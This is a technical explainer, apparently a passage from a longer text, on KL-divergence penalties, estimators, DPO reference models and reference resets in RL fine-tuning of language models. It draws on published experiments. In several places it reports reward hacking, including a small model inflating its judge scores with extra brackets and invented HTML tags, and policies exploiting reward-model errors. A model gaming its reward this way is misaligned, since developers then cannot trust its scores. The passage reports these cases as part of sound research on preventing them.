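Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The better one has a probability of 0.01 under the reference model, and its reward is 1 higher than the other's.

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Final probability of the better answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
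| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.996 | 4.56 |

At β = 0.5, a perfectly trained policy would still give the worse answer 93 percent of the time. The better answer becomes more likely than the worse one only when β falls below 1/ln 99, or about 0.22. If the reward difference were 0.1 instead of 1, that threshold would be ten times lower, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

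### Inherited odds and lost diversity

If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, no reward can make the best policy write it. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a probability of one in a trillion has nearly the same effect. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 would raise that probability to about one in 45 million. The policy would probably never sample the answer during training and so would never receive the reward for it.

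*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the converse, that if every answer has some probability under the reference model, every answer keeps some under the best policy. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers. In practice, though, the probability an answer keeps can be tiny. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and differ by 0.1 in reward. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the best policy makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

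When two answers get the same reward, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. Suppose the reference model's short biographies of Dorothy Hodgkin mention penicillin nine times as often as insulin, and the reward is the same for both. The best policy then keeps the same 9-to-1 ratio at any β, because β only scales reward differences and there is none here. The same is true of any other habit the reward doesn't measure, such as a stock opening phrase or a slanted choice of examples.

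To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model had favored. Under the formula, the best policy would have kept the starting model's odds, so this result is worse than predicted unless those odds were already extreme.

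Two later papers offer explanations for the extra loss. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common outcomes get no advantage from their frequency. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Training must then end in an imperfect one, and when β is small, a slight advantage in correctness outweighs a large difference in KL divergence. At β = 0.001, a policy that is right half a percentage point more often scores higher as long as it is less than 5 nats further from the reference model.

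The direction of the divergence also matters for diversity. The usual penalty, KL(π, π_ref), averages over what the policy writes, so it only slightly penalizes the policy for no longer writing some answers. Suppose the reference model uses two approaches to a problem equally often, and the policy uses one of them only once in a thousand attempts. The usual divergence is 0.69 nats, which subtracts only 0.07 from the reward at β = 0.1. The reversed divergence, KL(π_ref, π), averages over what the reference model writes and is 2.76 nats. It would grow without limit as the policy used the rarer approach even less, while the usual divergence would never exceed 0.7 nats.

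*ARMOR* (2026) measured the KL divergence in both directions during training. Raising β sharply reduced the usual divergence, but the reversed one fell much more slowly. A low KL reading therefore doesn't show that the policy has kept the reference model's range of answers. *ARMOR* attributes this to the usual penalty's tendency to concentrate the policy on a few kinds of answer. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this general explanation, because the best policy under either direction can favor many answers or few, depending on β and the rewards. The best policy under either direction also keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers. But their analysis covers the optimal policy, and *ARMOR* measured policies that may have been far from optimal.

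Whether a stronger penalty helps depends on the reference model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a stronger penalty preserves diversity if the reference model is already capable, though it somewhat lowers training accuracy. If the reference model is weak, the penalty can hold back learning.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good answer, finds the good answer in the batch that is most likely under the reference model, and gives rarer good answers a compensating bonus. In the 9-to-1 example, with β at 0.1, the bonus would be 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22, which makes both biographies equally likely under the best policy. Many MARA runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. On creative chat prompts, the average number of distinct answers was 3.96 with GRPO,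 4.14 with MARA using the usual divergence, and 4.62 with MARA using the reversed one. The smaller gain was within the margin of error, and a second measure based on similarity of meaning showed no improvement.

### Estimating the divergence token by token

There are far too many possible answers to calculate the KL divergence exactly, so training estimates it from the answers the policy has sampled. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text so far. Its log ratio is therefore a sum:

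log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = sum over tokens of log [π(token) / π_ref(token)]

For each token, developers can choose among three common estimators. With δ as the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's, they are

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ · (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true divergence is 0.144 nats.

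| Sampled token | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.5 against 0.25) | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Second (0.5 against 0.75) | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

Both k1 and k3 are right on average, while k2 is slightly too high. In this example k3 also varies much less from token to token, and it is never negative. These properties made k3 popular. GRPO uses it, while PPO-based training typically uses k1.

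Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3's variance, though usually low, can be infinite when the two models differ greatly on rare outputs. Because δ contains an exponential, k3 causes similar trouble when an algorithm applies it to a whole answer at once. If the answer is e^20 times as probable under the reference model, k2 is 200 but k3 is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) switched to k2 for this reason, and training on Sudoku puzzles became stable.

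### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-based training subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. In practice, the two placements can train the policy toward different targets, although Shen and colleagues' view that only the placement differs is true of the objective as written.

When the KL estimate is part of the reward, it is a plain number that makes the sampled answer more or less attractive. When it is part of the loss, the software differentiates it, calculating how the estimate would change if the policy's weights changed. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this calculation covers only part of the effect of changing the weights. It includes the change in each answer's log ratio but leaves out the change in how often the policy writes that answer.

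The consequences depend on the estimator:

- With k1 in the loss, the expected gradient is zero. The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the changes cancel on average, and the penalty contributes only noise.
- With k2 in the loss, the gradient is correct, even though k2 misestimates the divergence itself. Liu and colleagues prove that it matches k1 in the reward when the sampled answers come from the current policy.
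- With k3 in the loss, training minimizes the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref, π).

The last case, the reversed penalty, leads to a different best policy. In the two-answer example, it gives the better answer a final probability of 0.90 instead of 0.996 at β = 0.1, and 0.51 instead of 0.07 at β = 0.5. Two developers could therefore report the same β and rewards but be training toward policies that behave very differently.

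Liu and colleagues compare how strongly the correct gradient and the gradient from k3 in the loss pull on a sampled answer. Their coefficients are log(π/π_ref) and 1 − π_ref/π, respectively. If an answer is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the coefficients are 4.6 and 0.99. If it is 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99. So k3 in the loss does little to restrain an answer that has become too common, but it can pull very hard on one that has become rare.

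*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the company that introduced GRPO, identifies this second situation as a weakness of the original method. It corrects this by multiplying k3 by the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy that generated the answer. This makes the gradient unbiased and also accounts for the answers having come from an older policy, which Liu and colleagues say implementations usually neglect.

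A token-by-token loss also ignores how an early token affects which tokens follow and how far those will diverge. Tang and Munos show that such a loss captures only part of the full gradient, which penalizes each token for the log ratios of all later tokens as well as its own. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) includes the penalty for later tokens in each token's weight. It uses k1, which can be positive or negative, because k3 is never negative and would always push the weight in the same direction.

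### What the estimators did in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems. They tested each of the estimators k1 and k3 in both placements, with values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient, stable | No pull on average, unstable in several runs |
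| k3 | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Wrong gradient, stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model's scores with k1 were higher by a relative average of 6.21 percent on mathematics tests and 19.06 percent on college science questions. For the Llama model, the gains were 15.94 percent in mathematics and 3.65 percent in science.

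Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to the correct gradient. But a given β doesn't produce the same pull in both versions, and both did better with a weaker penalty. The Qwen accuracies, in percent, show how much this could matter:

| Penalty | β | MATH500 | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.05 | 64.0 | 50.8 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.05 | 61.3 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 52.5 |
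| k1 in the reward | 0.1 | 61.4 | 41.9 | 35.3 | 51.7 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.1 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 28.6 | 42.5 |

The second and third rows are almost identical, so halving β did about as much for this model as correcting the gradient. In the same comparison, Llama with k3 and the smaller β scored lower on MATH500 (41.9 against 46.2) but higher in chemistry and biology. The evidence against the other two versions is stronger. Every run with k3 in the reward partly or completely collapsed. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable, and the Qwen runs that stayed stable did about as well as training without a penalty.

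Besides preserving the reference model's behavior, a small penalty can stabilize training. When Shah and colleagues trained on answers from much older versions of the policy, as large training systems often do to save time, runs without a penalty became unstable. Adding either of the two stable versions of the penalty, with β at only 0.005, prevented this.

### Many reasoning tokens, few decisions

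Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, small changes to a long passage can add more to the penalty than a large change to one decision. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that check their own work. It divides an answer into attempts, each with perhaps hundreds of reasoning tokens, and decisions about whether to stop or try again. An attempt with L tokens contributes L terms to the penalty, while the decision after it contributes one.

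If training shifts each of 300 reasoning tokens by an average of 0.01 nats, the total is 3 nats. Raising the probability of trying again from 10 to 60 percent adds only 0.75 nats, although it changes the model's behavior far more. The reward, by contrast, applies the same advantage to the reasoning and to the decision to try again. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty constrains the reasoning tightly and the decisions comparatively little.

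Their experiment supports part of this account. They trained models to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers and tested them on other sizes. On three-digit by six-digit problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning got 90 percent right, compared with 49 percent for a model trained to imitate worked examples with self-corrections. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, the scores were 34 and 0 percent. The reinforcement learning model still rejected about half of its wrong attempts on the harder problems, while the imitation model accepted nearly all of its wrong attempts. But the experiment didn't compare training with and without a KL penalty, so it doesn't show that the penalty's uneven weight caused the difference.

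The same arithmetic can help preserve a policy's reasoning. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without correct answers, in which the policy earns reward for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The policy can cheat by replacing its reasoning with something that always leads to the same result. The paper proves that the KL penalty for doing this grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning, provided that the shortcut changes a constant fraction of the tokens. A shortcut that changes only a few tokens would avoid this growing penalty.

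### When a few tokens decide the result

The KL penalty for changing a single token can be large if the reference model was confident about it. Raising a token's probability from 1 to 90 percent adds 3.8 nats of KL divergence, more than the 300 small shifts above. This becomes a problem when the reference model is wrong about a token that decides the result.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, found such points in an addition task. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers up to a certain length, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers. Most of the steps were familiar, and the errors occurred at a few "critical tokens", where the model had to process an extra digit but tended to continue as if the number were shorter. A mistake there almost always made the final answer wrong.

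In training on eight-digit numbers, after pretraining on up to seven, the ordinary penalty repeatedly pulled the probability of the correct critical token back to its initial level. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore weighted each token's penalty by the reference model's certainty:

certainty = (maximum entropy − entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution) / maximum entropy

They raised this number, which lies between 0 and 1, to a chosen power. With a power of 10, for example, a token with certainty 0.99 keeps 90 percent of its penalty, and one with certainty 0.7 keeps less than 3 percent. The reference model was noticeably less certain at the critical tokens than elsewhere, so the policy could change more freely there. It learned the task substantially better than with the ordinary penalty and kept the correct tokens at a high probability.

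The method relies on the reference model being unsure where it is wrong. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is confidently wrong, the penalty keeps nearly its full strength. They tested the method on only one simple task, using a model with 85 million parameters.

### The log ratio as a reward in DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the formula for the best policy in the other direction. Instead of starting from a reward and finding the policy, it treats the policy as the solution and asks what reward it implies. That reward is β · log(π/π_ref) + β · log Z. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. Training needs no separate reward model, only a fixed set of such pairs and the loss

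−log σ(β · (policy's log-odds − reference model's log-odds))

where the log-odds are the log probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Each pair's gradient is proportional to a weight, σ(−β · (policy's log-odds − reference model's log-odds)). At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls as the policy improves on the reference model.

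The loss depends on how much the policy improves on the reference model, so it is easy to reduce when the reference model is badly mistaken. Suppose the reference model's log-odds for a pair are −5, so it gives the rejected answer about 148 times the probability of the preferred one. Training has raised the policy's log-odds to −1, an improvement of 4, but the policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. At β = 1, the pair's weight has dropped to 0.02 and its loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.02, so the pair has almost stopped contributing to training while the policy still ranks it wrongly.

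Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. It is the DPO version of the two-answer example, where the best policy at β = 0.5 gave the better answer only 7 percent of the time. In both cases, training can reach its target while the reference model's preference still determines which answer is more likely.

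At β = 0.1, the weight in this example is still 0.40, so the problem is much milder. Yuan and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.1 for standard DPO, but log-odds between whole answers can be far larger than 5 in magnitude. If tokens have an average log probability of −0.5, an answer with 100 extra tokens has a log probability 50 nats lower, and log-odds of −50 at β = 0.1 have the same effect as −5 at β = 1.

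Yuan and colleagues found that a better reference model helps only partly. They tested three versions of Llama-3-8B on a standard preference dataset, and even the strongest gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45 percent of pairs. Some of these cases may be due only to length, because a longer answer usually has a lower total probability, however good it is.

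Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces the reference model's log-odds with zero whenever they are negative. A pair that the reference model ranks correctly keeps its usual comparison. For one that it ranks wrongly, the policy has to improve in absolute terms. With reference log-odds of −5, the weights compare as follows:

| Policy's log-odds | DPO, β = 1 | HyPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | HyPO, β = 0.1 |
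|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| −1 (still wrong) | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| +1 (correct) | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

In a test that changed only this part of the loss, the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly rose from 55.9 to 60.4 percent. HyPO's answers won 55.9 percent of direct comparisons with DPO's. Across the main benchmarks, the average relative improvement over DPO was 41.2 percent, but the version tested there also used a stronger reference model and required a larger margin for every pair. Removing both additions eliminated about half of the gain over DPO in the Llama tests.

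HyPO also removes a safeguard against mislabeled pairs. If a human or a judge labeled the wrong answer as preferred and the reference model favors the right one, ordinary DPO soon reduces the weight of that pair. HyPO keeps pushing the policy toward the wrong answer, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the ordinary comparison between two answers and adds a third, which the reference model produces by always choosing the most probable token. Training lowers the policy's probability of writing this third answer only while the policy ranks the original pair wrongly. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) addresses preferred answers that are extremely unlikely under a fixed reference model. It trains on progressively harder pairs and updates the reference model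 between stages to keep the gap between the two models from growing large enough to make the gradient vanish.

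## Resetting, loosening or dropping the KL reference

The remedies for DPO change how much weight the reference model gets, or which model serves as the reference. Developers of long reinforcement learning runs face a similar choice, because a reference model that suits the first few hundred steps may limit the policy's improvement after several thousand.

### Why a long run stalls

With a fixed reference model, the KL penalty gives training an end point. In the earlier two-answer example, with β at 0.5, training reaches that point when the better answer's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.07. Its log ratio is then 1.94 nats, so the penalty reduces its 1-point reward lead by 0.97, to 0.03. The worse answer has become slightly less likely, which gives it a bonus of 0.03. The totals are now equal, so neither answer has an advantage and learning stops.

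The penalty also becomes less informative. Suppose the policy has learned a method of proof that the earlier model almost never used. Every answer that uses the method has a large log ratio, so the penalty discourages the method as a whole and does little to separate sound proofs from unsound ones.

A reference reset copies the current policy into the reference model. All log ratios return to zero, and the better answer is again ahead by 1. If each stage of training reaches its best policy, it multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^(1/β), or 7.4:

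| Stage | Probability at the start | Probability at the end | β that would give the same result without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 7% | 36% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 36% | 80% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 80% | 97% | 0.125 |

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive that i stages of training, with the reference reset between stages, have the same solution as a single run with a penalty of β/i. Each stage multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by e^(r/β), so i stages multiply the original probabilities by e^(i·r/β). In theory, then, resets gradually loosen the penalty, and the distance from the original model can keep growing.

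### Resets in long reasoning runs

A later update of the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* credits resets to Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), a 2025 method from Nvidia. It says that without resets, training on checkable problems stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL divergence dominates the objective. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write out its reasoning, and trained it on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They set β at 0.0001 and reset the reference model when validation scores fell or leveled off. At each reset they also cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of each update.

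| Run | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training on four of the five types of problem | Scores rose, then became unstable |
| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following problems added | The model began repeating answers without stopping |
| 4–5 | Penalty for answers that did not end properly | Gains leveled off |
| 6–7 | Two resets, 32 answers per prompt instead of 16 | Scores and answer length rose |
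| 8 | Room for longer answers, 16 per prompt | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The final model improved on the starting model by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model had often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag.

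Run 2 is the best evidence for resets because the settings stayed the same. When the researchers extended Run 1 without a reset, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. But the reset changed the optimizer's state as well as the reference model, and *Scaling Up RL* does not test the two separately. With β at 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats would subtract only 0.01 from the reward, so the penalty seems unlikely to have dominated the objective, unless it did so through the k3 estimator, which can have a very strong effect on answers that have become rare. Clearing the optimizer's state may explain much of the reset's benefit.

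DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, with β at 0.001 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason without supervised fine-tuning, trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such intervals. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. If every interval had reached its best policy, the final policy would have matched the best policy under a single penalty toward the original model with β at about 0.00004. DeepSeek did no comparison run with a fixed reference model.

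The rewards in that run came from programs that checked answers and format. DeepSeek was more careful with learned reward models. The company used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's last training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

### Resets against a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summarizing Reddit posts, a task where they could measure something close to the true reward. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label pairs of summaries, then trained a second reward model on these labels to supply the proxy reward for training. They then used the gold model to compare each finished policy's summaries with summaries written by people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won.

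| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | DPO with reference updates | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models, 8 for Pythia 2.8B, and none for Qwen 1.5B, which already had the highest win rate.

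Unlike the Nvidia team, Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps, and kept training after the reward had leveled off. Longer intervals generally worked better but took more computation. They also used a much stronger penalty with resets. For the Pythia models, they searched β from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.10 without.

No fixed β worked as well as resets, which suggests that resets do more than loosen the penalty. The researchers compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06, which the β/i rule makes equivalent after five stages. After about 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, as the rule predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Lowering β to β/i at each stage while keeping the original reference model beat a constant β but still did worse than resetting.

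These results are consistent with the derivation because the rule describes the policy training would reach if every stage ran to its optimum, and real stages stop short of that. Two policies can therefore have the same proxy reward but produce different summaries, some of which exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### The flat-optimum explanation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of optimum that training finds. An optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. Two summaries that say nearly the same thing should get similar scores. If a reward model scores them very differently, at least one score is probably wrong. A policy at a sharp optimum is more likely to depend on such errors.

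Measurements from the Pythia 1B run fit this account. After each reset, the gradient grew suddenly and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank and the optimum became flatter. The reward model also predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately on the policy's own summaries, so the next stage began where the reward model was more reliable.

The proof behind the explanation assumes a true reward that changes smoothly and continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which text does not have. A flat optimum can also be wrong. For the run with a gradually lowered β, the researchers offer the simpler reason that resets keep the policy near the good region found in the previous stage, while a weaker pull toward the original model does not. That reason would hold whether or not the region was flat.

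A more direct test is to encourage flatness without any reference model. Gradient regularization maximizes

average reward − γ · (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the second term, the software computes a gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes another. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the slope is changing. In one setup, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost beside the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

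The researchers compared all the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the results against stored answers. The table again shows win rates in percent.

| Regularization | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
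| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Here resets were no better than a fixed reference model overall. When the researchers repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline twice, resets scored lower than the fixed reference in one comparison (22.3 against 25.1) and higher in the other (42.4 against 38.5), which used the most accurate of the three reward models. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and often stopped earlier, which may have left too little time for repeated stages. The large gains on Reddit summaries are therefore weak evidence that resets will help as much elsewhere. The evidence for gradient regularization is more consistent.

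### What the penalty is worth under different rewards

The same paper tested the KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the final answer. The other came from a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was given the correct answer and graded the policy's solution from 1 to 5. Both setups added rewards for correct formatting. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

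| Regularization | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When the program scored the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's result by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the judge scored them, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems unless it was regularized in some way. In the 0.5B run without regularization, the policy learned to raise its scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A KL penalty thus helps most when the policy can easily exploit the reward, and can do more harm than good when it can't.

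The size of that harm is uncertain because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these experiments, and the 1.5B results come from single runs. A β below 0.05 might have hurt the smaller model less.

Even when a program checked the answers, the unregularized policy got worse at the hardest questions in MATH, a more difficult set. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy on those questions fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent, while its accuracy on the easiest rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent. With gradient regularization, accuracy rose on both the hardest and easiest questions.

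### References that follow the policy

A reference model can also move a little at every step. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tried this with DPO and two related methods. Their "hard" update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps. Their "soft" update takes a weighted average of the two models' weights after each step:

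new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference

Trust Region DPO addresses the shrinking weights that DPO gives to answer pairs as training proceeds. The probabilities of both answers in a pair often fall together during training, and the researchers suspect that the shrinking weights make this decline hard to reverse. A hard update returns every pair's weight to 0.5.

The values of α they used were high enough to make averaging little gentler than copying. With α at 0.6, the original weights make up only 1 percent of the reference model after five steps, so the reference closely follows the policy. With α at 0.01, the original weights would still make up 37 percent after a hundred steps.

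An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained from its base version had a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 18.2 with ordinary DPO, 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates. Trained from the instruction-tuned version, it scored 40.3 with ordinary DPO, 43.5 with soft updates and 42.8 with hard updates. Both ordinary DPO scores came from another group's published runs. In the researchers' own dialogue comparisons, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with soft updates won 35.0 percent of cases against ordinary DPO and lost 40.6 percent.

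Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that lowering β was not enough. At the same KL divergence from the original model, GPT-4 rated the answers higher when the reference model had moved. But in the Reddit experiment above, updating DPO's reference model gave almost no benefit. Ackermann and colleagues suggest the reason is that DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks that resets could help avoid.

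He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the original model in the penalty and add the current one. They start from a conflict within PPO between clipping and the KL penalty. As the current policy moves away from the original model, fewer policies are close to both, and some good ones become unreachable. Their penalty is

β · [α · KL(π, original model) + (1 − α) · KL(π, current policy)]

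where "current policy" means the policy at the start of the update. This is equivalent to a single penalty toward a blend of the two models, in which each answer's log-odds are a weighted average. If the original model gives the better of two answers a probability of 0.01, the current policy gives it 0.5, and α is 0.5, the blend gives it 0.09.

The blend moves with the policy but always includes the original model. Once the policy stops changing, the second divergence is zero, and only the penalty toward the original remains, with coefficient αβ. So splitting the penalty weakens the pull toward the original by a fixed factor, whereas every reset weakens it further.

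In a test on helpfulness, ordinary PPO beat the starting model in 80.9 percent of comparisons. PPO with the split penalty won 88.4 percent, or 90.4 percent when it also kept the clipping. He and colleagues also report more reward at the same KL divergence, so the gain did not come only from letting the policy move further. They then turned the objective into a simpler method in which the policy imitates its own sampled answers. An answer gets more weight if it has a high advantage, and less if the policy makes it much more likely than the original model did.

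### Replacing the reference with entropy

Some methods for learning from fixed pairs of answers work well without a reference model. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), for example, compares the average log probability per token of the two answers and requires the preferred one to lead by a set margin. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that its loss can be derived from reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. They then asked whether the same bonus could replace the KL penalty when the policy generates new answers during training:

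reward = r(x, y) − (β / length of y) · log π(y | x)

Less probable answers earn a larger bonus. Without the division by length, this would be a KL penalty toward a reference model that assigns every string of text the same probability. A penalty toward such a model does not discourage gibberish.

They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with reference summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where a KL penalty works well, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized with every entropy bonus they tried, so the proxy reward rose while the summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the better runs won 50 to 55 percent of comparisons, compared with 30 to 35 percent before training. But training without the bonus reached about 50 percent, so the bonus contributed little.

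Without a KL penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, though it did well at a rate 20 times higher with the penalty. Much tighter clipping did not help either. In the failed runs, entropy rose as the summaries got worse, so the entropy bonus was rewarding the decline in quality.

The two models ended almost equally far from their reference models, but only the larger one collapsed, so distance alone did not explain the collapse. Even with a KL penalty, a slightly different β could turn a good run into an over-optimized one. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids these problems because its dataset is fixed and its margin partly replaces the reference model. In online training, by contrast, the policy can keep producing new answers that the reward model scores too highly.

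### What open-weight developers do in 2026

For reasoning tasks with checkable answers, many developers have dropped the KL term. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the large models trained without it. *Scaling Up RL* cites DAPO, a 2025 training method, among the works that argue for dropping the term, on the grounds that a model naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns to reason. *Scaling Up RL* itself argues against dropping it for models that already reason well, because in its tests even a small KL penalty slowed the loss of variety in the policy's answers.

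In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert reports that the trend continued in 2026. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert says the same of the earlier Kimi K2, but Ackermann and colleagues say that K2 used a KL penalty. Lambert links the penalty's smaller role to checkable rewards, which he considers much harder to over-optimize than learned reward models.

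The growth of tool use has also changed what developers need to control. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and training may update the policy several times in the meantime. The software that generates text can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on it. According to Lambert, the main danger is now a mismatch between the policy and the version that generated the data, the "old policy" of PPO and GRPO. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 therefore ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two.

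While developing TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. They set β to zero in the final version.

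## Does staying close to the earlier model prevent reward hacking?

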